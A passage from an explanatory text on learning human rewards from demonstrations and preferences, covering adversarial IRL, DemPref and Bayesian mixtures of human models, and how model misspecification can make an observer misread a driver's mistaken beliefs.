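In the simplest example, one action leads to a good place, worth 1 per step, and another leads to a bad place, worth −1 per step. The expert always aims for the good place but accidentally ends up in the bad one on one trip in ten. The learner always reaches the place it aims for. A standard maximum causal entropy learner tries to match how often the expert visits each place, so it deliberately goes to the bad place on one trip in ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses 1.8 of the 18 points that separate the best policy from the worst.

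Viano and colleagues add an opponent during training who takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst available move. If the opponent takes over on one trip in ten, those trips account for the expert's failures, so the learner can match the expert while always aiming for the good place. Removing the opponent after training also removes the loss it caused.

The method therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how different the environments are. In simulated grids, it beat the standard method as the expert's environment became noisier. When that environment had little noise, it sometimes did slightly worse because it had learned to guard against failures that rarely happened. The main comparisons overstate its performance because they use the best of several opponent strengths. There is no general proof that it does better, and the general limit on its loss is usually looser than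 the standard method's.

It also does not cover the driver who believes the slow route takes 9 minutes. The expert in Viano and colleagues' work plans correctly for the environment where the demonstrations take place. The driver, however, has the same roads as the observer, and only the driver's beliefs about them are wrong.

### Asking as well as watching

A robot can also ask people what they prefer. In DemPref, a method from Palan (2019), *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, the robot roughly estimates the reward from demonstrations, then asks the person to choose between pairs of paths. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) explains that demonstrations come first because they are informative, though noisy, and a well-chosen comparison can then settle a specific doubt. In a user study, people rated a robot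 trained with DemPref as better at learning what they wanted than one trained by standard inverse reinforcement learning.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that combining preferences and demonstrations worked better than using either alone, and that about 1,000 comparisons were enough to outperform imitation in seven of nine video games. But comparisons by real people worked less well than simulated ones, and sometimes led the program to get stuck in repetitive, pointless behaviour.

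Different kinds of evidence leave different gaps. In a grid experiment in *MAVRL* (2026), demonstrations gave precise estimates of the reward along the expert's path but little information elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid but could make places that people only pass through seem better than they were. Ratings identified the goal, and signals to stop identified places to avoid. Using all four together gave an estimate close to the true reward.

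New evidence can correct a bias only if the bias doesn't also affect that evidence. Suppose we ask the driver with the false belief to choose between a 10-minute and a 15-minute journey. The question states the times, so the mistaken belief doesn't matter, and a driver who answers by the usual noisy rule will choose the shorter journey 88% of the time. If we instead ask about the same two routes by name, the driver will usually choose the slow one, and the answers will confirm the error.

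Even when the questions are good, there must be enough answers to outweigh the recorded mornings. If the program fits a single cost per minute to both sources, it needs about 27 answers to give the inferred cost the right sign after 100 mornings, and about 270 after 1,000. When the program treats both sources as equally reliable, the larger one has more influence. The usual practice of training on demonstrations and then refining on preferences avoids this problem, but *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* warns that information found only in the demonstrations may be forgotten.

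Collecting more answers can also make a robot perform worse. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested DemPref with simulated people who cared about a feature missing from the robot's model. The robot's performance fell as they answered more questions, because it interpreted their answers using only the features in its model.

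### Keeping several human models

An observer who can't choose one human model, or planner, can assign prior probabilities to several and update them on the observed behaviour. The probability of the behaviour given a reward is then the sum of its probabilities under each planner, each weighted by that planner's prior. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this sum can't be computed until someone chooses the weights, so normative assumptions are still needed, now in the form of a prior.

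This can work well with only a few models. Suppose the observer of the mistaken driver considers two models, one in which the driver knows the times and one in which the driver thinks the slow route takes 9 minutes. If the reward depends only on minutes, data from 100 mornings will typically favour the second model by more than a thousand to one.

If the observer doesn't know how long the driver thinks the routes take, and allows that the driver may value the view on the slow route, it can't tell from the record whether the driver has a false belief or values the view at six minutes. Accounting for both possibilities can still improve the assistant's decision. The 10-minute route is better by the value of five minutes if the driver has a false belief, and the slow route is better by the value of one minute if the driver likes the view. An assistant that maximises expected reward should therefore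 take the 10-minute route if it gives the false belief a probability above one in six.

The drawback of including more models is that they may cancel out. For example, an observer who considered a perverse driver just as likely as an ordinary one would assign every route the same expected reward, and so could not help the driver.

A Bayesian posterior gives no protection when every model it considers is wrong. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under general conditions, the posterior concentrates near the best-fitting of the available models, as the maximum-likelihood estimate does. The models' probabilities must add up to 1, so as the others fit worse and worse, the least bad one receives nearly all the probability. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) traces the study of this effect to work by Berk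 in 1966.

The stated uncertainty can be wrong too. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that when the model is wrong, a range that should contain the right value 90% of the time may do so far more or less often, even if the model is centred on the right value. In a simulation in *Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Conditional Moment Models* (2021), ranges meant to contain their target 90% of the time did so 86% of the time with 250 observations and 80% with 1,000.

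The model that fits best needn't be the one closest to the truth about the person. Suppose the observer of the same driver considers only two models: the driver knows the times, or the driver thinks the slow route takes 13 minutes. The second model is nearer the truth, since the driver does underestimate that route, but it fits the record slightly worse, with a KL divergence of 0.091 against 0.070. After 300 mornings, the observer will typically give odds of several hundred to one that the driver knows the times and enjoys long journeys.
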